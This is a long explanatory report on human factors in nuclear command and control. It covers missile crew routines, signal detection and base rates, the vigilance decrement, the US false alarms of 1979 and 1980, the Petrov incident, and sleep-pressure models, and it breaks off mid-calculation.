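# Human factors in nuclear command and control: fatigue, noise, organisational culture and the lessons for overseeing automated systems

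## Who keeps watch over nuclear weapons and what the job demands

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits interact with equipment, tasks and organisations. It is especially important in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, carry the decision on nuclear use and transmit or withhold orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American network includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. People still do much of the monitoring and make all the decisions. They work through the night, mostly with nothing to report, but some would have to act within minutes if something did happen. Researchers have studied for decades how lost sleep, workplace noise and an employer's rewards and punishments affect this kind of work. The same questions apply to people who supervise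 automated systems.

### From a warning to an order

American satellites are the first to detect a missile launch. Their infrared sensors pick up the heat from a large rocket's plume almost at once, and ground stations send the data to three command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, which the United States and Canada run together; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), early-warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command would then report the launch to their commanders, with an initial judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can confirm or contradict the satellites, though for a long-range missile only about ten minutes after launch. Because satellites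 and radars rely on different physics, a single fault should not easily produce the same false picture on both.

If the crews are confident enough, duty officers open an emergency conference and add people of rising seniority until the president joins. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call him straight away. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He can choose from prepared options in a satchel that an aide carries, ask for a different option, or wait. To give an order, he identifies himself with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon command centre then sends the formal order, called an emergency action message, to missile crews, submarines and other commands. If an attack destroys the command posts on the ground, crews aboard two types of aircraft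 can take over their work. One of these aircraft, the Navy's E-6B, also relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to assess the warning and decide how to respond. That figure assumes he wants to launch before the warheads land. He may prefer to wait, since American submarines at sea might survive a first strike, but the early-warning crews cannot assume he will and have to work to the shorter timetable.

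Two groups at the end of the chain of command would carry out a launch order, missile officers underground and submarine crews at sea. About 90 officers at a time sit in pairs in 45 underground control centres, which together control 400 missiles (Phippen, 2023, *Only the best come north*). *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986), a physician's review of the research of the time, described submarine patrols that took crews from their families for two or three months, in monotony and confinement that affected all but the most stable. The boats then spent a month being refitted, often with complicated repairs to finish by a deadline.

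### One missileer's alert

A missileer is a US Air Force officer who keeps watch over land-based nuclear missiles from one of those underground centres. In this report, "alert" means a missileer's period of duty there, and "alarm" means a warning signal. The Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers* follows First Lieutenant Gordon Lam through an alert at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in October 2018.

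Lam's day began with a briefing at 7:30 a.m., half an hour late because of traffic at the main gate. Five two-person crews went over the weather and the risks to the mission. Lam and his crew commander, First Lieutenant Allison Riffle, then drove two hours to their site, where a typing error on a form can delay a crew for several hours. They collected a hot meal from the cook and went down 60 or 70 feet to the launch control centre, which missileers call the capsule.

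The handover between crews takes about an hour in the squadron where Lam later served, according to Valle's *90 @ Nite*, an undated Air Force feature on night workers. *Inside the Capsule*, by Caldwell, describes how crews at a Montana base in 2026 meet face to face so that the post is never empty, and the outgoing pair brief their successors before leaving. At Minot in North Dakota, according to Phippen, the new crew take custody of ten missiles by signing a logbook. On these figures, a crew may have been at work for more than three hours before its 24-hour watch begins, and it still has to drive home afterwards.

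The watch is mostly routine. The officers run tests and checklists, keep track of maintenance teams at the missile silos and, in the quieter night hours, check communications with other centres. They take turns resting so that one of them is always awake. Missileers told Valle that each crew decides how to divide the rest time. An officer covering the night might sleep from noon to six and then stay up until morning. Rest periods ran from four to ten hours, and one commander tried to give each person at least six. Officers can spend this time as they like, and some study for a degree.

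*Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) describes a small room where alarms go off around the clock and only a thin curtain separates the bed from the officer on watch at the console. The crew told Jean, a visiting reporter, that sleep was difficult, but she reported no measurements of sound or sleep.

Some interruptions are not trivial. Phippen describes one of Major Kevin Johnston's alerts at Minot, when a gyroscope inside a missile set off an alarm, then another did, until all ten missiles in his charge were showing faults. The fault codes did not explain the cause, but as Johnston went through his checklist he remembered a training slide about distant earthquakes. He called the security and maintenance teams, and a systems test cleared the alarm. There had been no danger, and the television later carried news of an earthquake on the other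 side of the world.

Missile officers must also respond to emergency action messages. One reached Lam's capsule within 15 seconds of a camera crew's arrival, and the officers sent the visitors back to the surface. No missileer has ever received an order to fire an armed missile at an enemy, but officers must take every message seriously. If a launch order came, they would check its codes to confirm it was genuine, work through a series of switches and turn a key.

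### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. In the summary by War on the Rocks, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Deterrence, the attempt to discourage an attack by threatening retaliation, depends on the first requirement, and protection against accident or mutiny depends on the second. The Defense Department's statement of purpose, quoted in the *Defense Primer*, includes both requirements.

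Ensuring retaliation conflicts in practice with preventing a mistaken launch. If a government lets lower-level commanders launch on their own authority early in a crisis, retaliation becomes more certain, but Arceneaux argues in an essay on command systems and strategic stability that the crisis also becomes more dangerous. An additional check on launch orders can stop a false order but can also delay a genuine one.

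For the people on duty, "always" means being ready at any time of day, 365 days a year. Somebody has to be on watch at four in the morning and meet the same standard as at noon. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, included this constant readiness in his account of how political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

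### Long idleness, then minutes

*Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, describes nuclear work as a job of two extremes. Operators have to stay watchful, although the great majority will never do what they trained for. If the call does come, they have very little time, and an error could be catastrophic.

Monotony and emergencies are both hard to handle, and switching from one to the other is harder. People stop noticing constant sounds and sights, and Abrams thought this was also true of guards and people who watch screens. In an emergency, there can be too much to take in. He pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where about a hundred alarms sounded in the control room. The operators, who had trained for accidents in which one thing goes wrong at a time, misread the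 situation, and several of their actions made it worse. Abrams also quoted the strategist Desmond Ball, who believed that most operators in military command posts had no training for the jump "from indifference to critical awareness". That was one expert's opinion in 1981, and it may not apply to crews today.

The Air Force relies on rehearsal to prepare its crews. Captain Ana Garzon, one of Lam's colleagues, told the Defense Department's reporters that a launch would be automatic, saying, "We're not even going to have to think about it." This is sensible training for a fixed sequence of steps, but it helps much less when the crew must work out what is happening, as with an odd reading on an early-warning screen or the gyroscope alarms Johnston received from all ten missiles. Rehearsals also tend to involve little surprise. The Air Force runs simulated launches about twice a year, and an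 officer who took part in one in September 2026 attributed the crew's readiness to months of planning, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. Such a test can show that the equipment and the procedure work, but it provides little evidence of how two officers would perform twenty hours into an uneventful alert.

### Fatigue, culture and two kinds of noise

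Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, time of day, long wakefulness or long work on one task. It includes more than sleepiness, so a rested officer can be fatigued after watching a console for too many hours, or at the very start of a shift that falls when they would normally be asleep.

The word "noise" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Acoustic noise is unwanted sound in the workplace or sleeping area, such as the alarms on the other side of the curtain. Judgement noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, whether different people make them or one person makes them on different occasions. For example, two early-warning officers show judgement noise if they study identical sensor data and one reports high confidence in an attack while the other reports low confidence.

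Organisational culture means the shared habits and expectations from which staff learn what is rewarded, what is punished and what to leave unsaid. It affects whether people report their own errors. Messmer and colleagues warn that harsh punishment can make people hide them.

### Slips and mistakes

Messmer and colleagues divide errors into mistakes and slips, following Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things*. A mistake is having the wrong goal or plan, while a slip is carrying out the right one incorrectly. A crew that took a false warning for a real attack would be making a mistake. This was the danger in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which the officer on duty judged correctly. An officer who knows that a blast door must be locked but forgets to lock it has made a slip.

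Some mistakes come from a wrong diagnosis, others from a wrong response to a correct one. Slips include forgotten actions, like the unlocked door, and wrong actions. The Chatham House paper's example of a wrong action is a 2007 flight in which an American crew unknowingly carried six nuclear missiles from Minot to Louisiana.

The division is useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A self-locking door prevents the slip of leaving it unlocked, but it doesn't help a crew that has misread its screens. The division fits some cases badly, though. Messmer and colleagues count falling asleep on duty as a slip, citing three missile operators at Minot who did so in 2008, but it is hard to see what action those officers were trying to carry out. Norman's categories describe the form an error takes, whereas fatigue is a cause that can lead to errors of either form.

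### The case for paying attention

The argument that any of this deserves money and effort has four premises:

1. Fatigue, acoustic noise, monotony and bad incentives make people perform worse.
2. These conditions are common in nuclear work.
3. The safeguards around the people do not absorb the whole effect.
4. Remedies exist.

The evidence that people perform worse in the early morning comes largely from outside the nuclear forces. Abrams reported that accidents and errors in round-the-clock industries rise between three and five in the morning, and that pilots in flight simulators also do worse at that time. Missileers' own descriptions establish that they experience broken sleep and monotony, but not how severe these problems are. The Chatham House paper lists several remedies, including a 2021 US Navy policy that protects sailors' hours of sleep, but it describes them only as promising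 and does not measure their effects.

A sceptic would dispute the third premise. Two types of sensor, two officers in each capsule, codes on every order and a conference of senior people help prevent one tired person from causing a disaster. No false warning has ever led to a nuclear launch, which is some evidence that these safeguards work. Yet the 2007 flight took place in an organisation with many safeguards, and a former official or expert interviewed by Messmer and colleagues said that large errors often grow out of small ones that staff have come to see as normal.

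A second officer may also add less protection than expected, because the two officers' lapses may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer overlooks one error in ten. If their lapses are independent, together they will overlook only one in a hundred. But two people who share a capsule also share its hours and alarms. If a bad night affects both, their lapses will coincide more often. In the worst case, the second officer catches nothing that the first misses, and the pair overlooks one error in ten. Nobody has published the real numbers for missile crews.

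### Why the evidence is mostly American

Most of what the public knows about this work concerns the United States. Messmer and colleagues, who consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, note that little is known about past accidents in most nuclear-armed states. Governments fear that the details would expose weaknesses in their forces or invite outside scrutiny. The US government has been more open than most, especially about incidents that had already become embarrassing.

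Even the American material needs some care. Caldwell and Valle wrote for Air Force public affairs offices, Phippen wrote for the laboratory that designed some of the warheads, and Jean saw the capsule on an escorted press tour. Such sources describe procedure well but are poor evidence of how often things go wrong. Whether their accounts apply to Russian, Chinese or Pakistani crews depends on the topic. A lost night's sleep should affect crews in any country in much the same way, but the effects of an inspection or a reprimand may differ.

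## Define what the person on watch must detect

Crews on watch must distinguish a nuclear missile attack, which has never happened, from other missile launches, which are common. In June 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 test launches a year. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), duty officers dismissed most of them quickly because the missiles were generally heading somewhere harmless. The crews therefore had regular practice at detecting launches but none at detecting an attack, so their skill at detecting launches is only weak evidence that they could detect an attack.

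### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, applies whenever someone must decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. If an attack is under way, the watcher can report it (a hit) or fail to report it (a miss). If there is no attack, the watcher can report one anyway (a false alarm) or correctly report nothing. The hit rate is the share of real events that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the watcher reports one.

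Signal detection theory treats the evidence on each occasion as a single number. This number varies around a low average on days without an attack, and would vary around a higher average on a day with one. The two ranges overlap, so the number can be higher on a day without an attack than it would be during a real one. The person on watch picks a threshold and reports everything above it.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. If both ranges form bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

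$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity depends on the sensors and on the watcher's skill, but the threshold is a choice. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. Only better sensors or better skill can move a watch onto a higher curve.

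A hypothetical warning system would detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Its sensitivity is about 5.4, which is very high. The table shows the effect of changing only its threshold. The last column assumes a one-in-a-million chance of an attack on any given day.

| Days with a false alarm | Attacks detected | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
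| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.5% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 75% | 2 in 5 |

Which row is best depends on how often attacks happen and what each error costs. The watcher should report an attack when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no attack})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where p is the base rate, C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M is the cost of a miss. With a base rate of one in a million, the first fraction on the right is about a million. The evidence must then be overwhelming unless a miss costs vastly more than a false alarm.

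The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it, so different responses need different warning thresholds. In 1980 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, sent bomber crews to start their engines on any warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that this was a necessary consequence of keeping the bombers on the ground, where an attack could destroy them. Starting an engine does little harm and is easy to reverse. Launching missiles needs a far higher threshold because nobody can call them back.

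### Why most warnings are false

The one-in-1,000 figure in the table surprises many people, since the system is right 99% of the time when there is an attack and 99.9% of the time when there isn't. It is easiest to see by counting days. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, the invented system would face one attack and would probably detect it. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,999 days. A crew looking at a warning has no way of knowing from the warning alone which of those 1,001 days it is. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

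$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{H\,p}{H\,p + F\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.99\times 0.000001}{0.99\times 0.000001 + 0.001\times 0.999999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

If a second system with the same error rates also gives a warning, and the two fail independently, the chance of a real attack rises from one in 1,000 to about one in two. If the second system is working and able to detect the missiles but shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. This is why the American practice is to check satellites against radars.

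The base rate also changes with politics. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on a given day rises to one in 1,000. The same single warning would then be real about half the time. A crew that has learned over quiet years to expect false alarms would be using too low a base rate in the crisis.

Real figures are available for 1979 and early 1980, when the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate a series of false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, this became a threat assessment conference. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

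In the 18 months to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, most of them about a heat source or other physical event the sensors had detected. Another 147 conferences, about one every four days, concerned possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place, and no missile attack conference had ever been held. Two of the four concerned real objects: an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands with a possible path towards the United States. Computer faults in November 1979 and June 1980 caused the other two.

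The satellites' threshold was deliberately low. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system had to avoid missing any launch without swamping its users with irrelevant data, and that this balance was "a continuing problem". The people in the conferences then applied a higher threshold.

### What happens to people who watch for rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrol seemed to miss more contacts as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes his best-known experiment. Each volunteer sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double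 jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 27 to 28% after that. This decline in detecting rare signals as monitoring continues is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it appeared between the first and second half hours, so cutting the watch from two hours to one would not have prevented it.

Psychologists have long argued about why watchers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from noise, might fall. Or they might come to expect nothing and raise their threshold, requiring stronger evidence before they report a signal. Suppose the hit rate drops from 84% to 72% while the false-alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.7%. Calculated sensitivity barely changes, so a higher threshold would explain the whole change. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 2%, the same drop in hits would mean that sensitivity had fallen. The remedies differ because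 a rest may restore sensitivity, whereas the threshold responds to what the watcher expects and what the employer rewards.

*Meta-analysis of the sensitivity decrement in vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) pooled 42 studies and found that sensitivity falls by an amount that varies greatly with the task. The fall depended on how often events arrived and whether the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. *A critical examination of the evidence for sensitivity loss in modern vigilance tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) disputed such findings. In many experiments volunteers make almost no false alarms even at the start, so that number can't fall much further, and a growing reluctance to report signals then looks like lost sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a design meant to separate the two explanations and found signs of both, along with lapses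 of attention. The decline in detection is well established, but its cause probably differs between tasks.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been on watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects on a cluttered screen, rather like an airport X-ray. When half the screens contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one screen in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but volunteers who rarely found one gave up searching sooner.

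Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with experiments in which the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. A later study of professionals supports Wolfe and colleagues. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, against 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer.

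How far the vigilance decrement applies to missile warning depends on the job. Mackworth's volunteers saw 24 signals an hour, and even one target in a hundred is far more than an early-warning officer will ever see. Nobody has run an experiment with signals as rare as an attack, so any figure for that case would be an extrapolation. The equipment also does much of the searching, so when an alarm sounds, the officer has to decide whether to believe an obvious signal rather than notice a faint one. The decrement is a more direct problem for guards and for anyone who scans a screen without an alarm to help. For the officer judging an alarm, the greater worry is that hundreds of false alarms may raise the threshold for belief so far that a real one is rejected. Lost sleep can also cause misses.

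### Planted test signals

Airports deal with rare targets by adding false ones. Software called threat image projection inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag. Screeners who flag it see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. Messmer and colleagues suggest similar small tests for people on nuclear duty, citing mock explosives in luggage as the model.

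Planted signals make targets less rare, which should lower a threshold that has drifted too high. They also give people feedback, which real work almost never provides. In one of the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback kept detection high in the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare. Finally, planted signals allow performance to be measured. An airport can estimate its screeners' hit rate by planting 1,000 fake bombs and counting the misses, but not from a year in which they found no bombs.

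That estimate covers only the kind of target that the software plants. Screeners may learn to recognise the artificial images. They may also flag more harmless bags, since a lower threshold increases both hits and false alarms. Missile warning poses a more serious difficulty, because the test relies on the person being tested believing that the threat might be real. At an airport, a mistaken belief leads to a bag search and a few minutes' delay. The American warning system was built to pass an attack warning to several command posts automatically, and in 1979 a simulated attack reached them without anyone's knowledge.

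### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at SAC in Nebraska and at the Pentagon's command centre. Earlier false alarms had shown a few odd tracks, but this one had all the features of a full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

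Within two weeks, Brown sent Carter an explanation in a secret memorandum, which William Odom, the White House military assistant, forwarded with a covering note. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) judged that the memorandum added little to what the president already knew. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that the attack was spurious and correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. They and the other command posts then compared the display with the satellites and radars, which were all working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up nothing from submarines, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions in less than 60 seconds, and NORAD's staff did in about a minute. A threat assessment conference concluded that the attack was false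 less than six minutes after the first alarm.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment. The two figures may have different starting and finishing points. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts conflict more seriously over whether nuclear forces raised their readiness. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest state of readiness and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Brown's is the first-hand account, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

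According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing new computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault (Hartinger 1980).

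A famous story about the November alarm is probably about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call about the November alarm at three in the morning and was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned it was false. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of that alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and the hour in Gates's story fits the June alarm much better.

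### The faulty chip of 1980

The next false alarms began on 28 May 1980. For six seconds, a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles and one at the Pentagon's reserve command post showed 9,000. Both screens cleared before anyone acted.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. According to the timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes, and the Pentagon's began to show 200 after twelve. The Pentagon then received a report of 220 long-range missiles, all of which had apparently already landed.

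Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff and identified three reasons why officers at the command posts disbelieved these warnings within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack could produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Officers could check the sensors at a glance, since the same boards showed the direct sensor readings next to the computer's output.

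Ending the incident took much longer than recognising it. Brown put recognition at two to three minutes, but the threat assessment conference closed only after 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer had called it mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under standard procedure, convening it also led the Pacific commander's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

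On 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false attack appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. A program engineers had added to catch the error failed to stop it, but NORAD quickly dismissed the warning and SAC stood its crews down after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts this as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, and the Defense Department's timeline both put it one level lower.

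Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message formatted like a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

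In response, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report and installed a display of its outgoing messages. New instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before sending crews to their bombers. He therefore needed more evidence before taking a minor precaution, and the check used up some of the few minutes in which the bombers could escape.

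### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The best-known false alarm is much less well documented. The public account comes mainly from the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who described the incident to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the system reported one American missile, then another. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, repeats the *Post*'s final count of five missiles.

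Petrov, who could not launch missiles himself, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. After about five minutes he told them it was false. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, so five made no sense as an opening strike. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from the United States would not have come into their view for some minutes. Petrov also spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut, and he later described the decision as a fifty-fifty guess. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes.

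### What a record without attacks can prove

Messmer and colleagues observe that this history contains many false alarms and no misses. They suggest that governments should therefore set their warning systems for greater specificity, meaning fewer false alarms, and that ROC curves could help find the best balance between false alarms and misses.

The observation is true, but it can't support the advice, because estimating how often a system misses attacks requires attacks, and there have been none. A system that would catch 99% of attacks and one that would catch 10% would both have missed none so far. The historical record provides the false-alarm rate, which is one axis of the ROC curve, but not the detection rate, which is the other.

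The 65 years without an attack, about 24,000 days, provide some evidence about the base rate, though less than one might hope. If the daily risk had been constant and independent from one day to the next, a standard statistical rule would put it below about one in 8,000, with 95% confidence. That limit is far higher than the one in a million in the worked example, and the true risk has certainly not been constant.

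Evidence on detection has to come from other sources, such as Soviet test launches, which gave the sensors real rockets to find. The system detected the Kuril Islands launches of March 1980 quickly enough for a conference to be called. Such tests can show whether satellites and radars pick up a launch in ordinary conditions, but not how they would perform against an enemy who had tried to blind them, or whether officers would believe what they saw.

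A better argument for the same advice compares the consequences of the two errors. If submarines at sea would survive a first strike, the president could still retaliate after a missed warning, whereas a launch on a false warning starts a nuclear war. That justifies a very high threshold for launching missiles, but not for moving bombers or command aircraft, which have only minutes to get away. People who are less confident that the submarines would survive or receive orders will want a lower threshold for both.

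### Sound judgement or good luck

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because the system was designed to let people overrule the computers and they had done so sensibly. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the 1980 alarms. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier Chatham House research that found human judgement had often averted nuclear incidents.

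The best argument for this reading is that the people involved had good reasons that worked repeatedly. When two unrelated faults occurred in 1979 and 1980, officers at several command posts compared the computer's picture with the sensors and found the contradiction within about three minutes. Duty officers also sorted through 147 possible threats in 18 months without needing to call the president, a record that chance would not produce. The outcome didn't depend on any one person being right, because several groups of officers would have had to believe a warning before it reached the president.

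The argument that they were lucky rests on the conditions in which they succeeded. In all three American false alarms, the sensors were working and showed nothing, and in 1980 the false data were absurd. Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, asks what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been at breaking point. Officers would then have seen a real launch on the sensors, or expected an attack much more strongly, and had less reason to doubt the computer. Wright also warns that several errors may one day combine. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a critic of American launch policy, believed that the safeguards themselves had weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching before enemy warheads landed.

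There were also too few serious cases for their good outcomes to be reassuring. If each of the alarms of 9 November, 3 June, 6 June and 26 September had carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which would be unacceptably high, the chance of surviving all four would still have been 66%. At one in a hundred, it would have been 96%. Four good outcomes therefore do little to show whether the risk was one in ten or one in a hundred.

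Petrov's case is the hardest to classify. He had a sound reason to doubt a report of five missiles, since he expected a first strike to be massive, but this rested on an assumption about American plans that he could not check. How much depended on him is also in dispute. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from a Russian research institute, questions the popular story that he saved the world. Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a mistaken report would not have led automatically to a launch. Blair, however, thought that leaders who were told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate.

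Both readings have the same gap in their evidence as the Chatham House advice. At the base rate in the worked example, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would be right 999 times in 1,000. Until an attack came, his record would match that of the most careful officer. The accounts of what people checked in 1979 and 1980 are therefore more useful than the outcomes, because they show officers distinguishing evidence of an attack from evidence that did not support one.

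Officials at the time saw the danger that false alarms could lead people to dismiss a real one. Brown promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found the government's complacency about false alarms disturbing. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had recognised that the data on 3 June was false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed. Crews could rehearse that sequence in a simulator, with real and false attacks mixed in an order they didn't know, but no government has published the results of such a test.

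## Understand how lost sleep changes performance

The American alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., and Petrov's came soon after midnight. Anyone judging a warning at such an hour is working when their body clock promotes sleep, and may also have slept badly or been up since early morning. Sleep researchers can predict fairly well how these conditions affect a group of people doing simple tasks that need steady attention, but they know much less about the effects on judgement or how a particular officer will cope.

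### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most predictions start from the two-process model, which the Zurich sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, the need for sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The other is the body clock, or circadian rhythm, which promotes wakefulness by day and sleep by night on a cycle of about 24 hours, regardless of how much the person has slept.

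The idea came from work on rats that Borbély (2022) recalls in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*. He and a colleague kept the animals awake for 24 hours and let them sleep just as their active period began. The slow brain waves of deep sleep increased at once and again 12 hours later, which suggested that lost sleep and the body clock were acting separately. When human volunteers stayed awake for 40.5 hours, their slow waves started the next night at a higher level than usual but declined at the usual rate.

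Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély used recordings of this kind to put numbers on the model in *Timing of human sleep* (1984). On a scale where sleep pressure cannot exceed 1, the formulas are

$$\text{awake: } S(t) = 1-(1-S_0)\,e^{-t/18.2} \qquad\qquad \text{asleep: } S(t) = S_0\,e^{-t/4.2}$$

where S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period and t is the number of hours since then. After 18.2 hours awake, the pressure has covered 63% of the distance to its maximum. After 4.2 hours asleep, it has lost 63% of its starting value. Sleep therefore lowers the pressure much faster than wakefulness raises it, which is why eight hours in bed can make up for sixteen out of it.

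A person falls asleep when sleep pressure reaches an upper threshold and wakes when it drops to a lower one. The body clock moves both thresholds up by day and down by night. In *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, Skeldon and Dijk (2025) give an example in which the thresholds average 0.67 and 0.17 and the clock shifts them by up to 0.12 either way. They put the clock's low point at about 6 a.m. in young adults.

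### A night on alert in numbers

Suppose an officer wakes at 06:00 with a sleep pressure of 0.17 and starts an alert at midday. She goes to bed at midnight, an alarm wakes her at two, she gets back to sleep at three, and she takes over the console at five. Her sleep pressure at midnight, two, three and five o'clock is

$$1-0.83\,e^{-18/18.2}=0.69 \qquad 0.69\,e^{-2/4.2}=0.43$$

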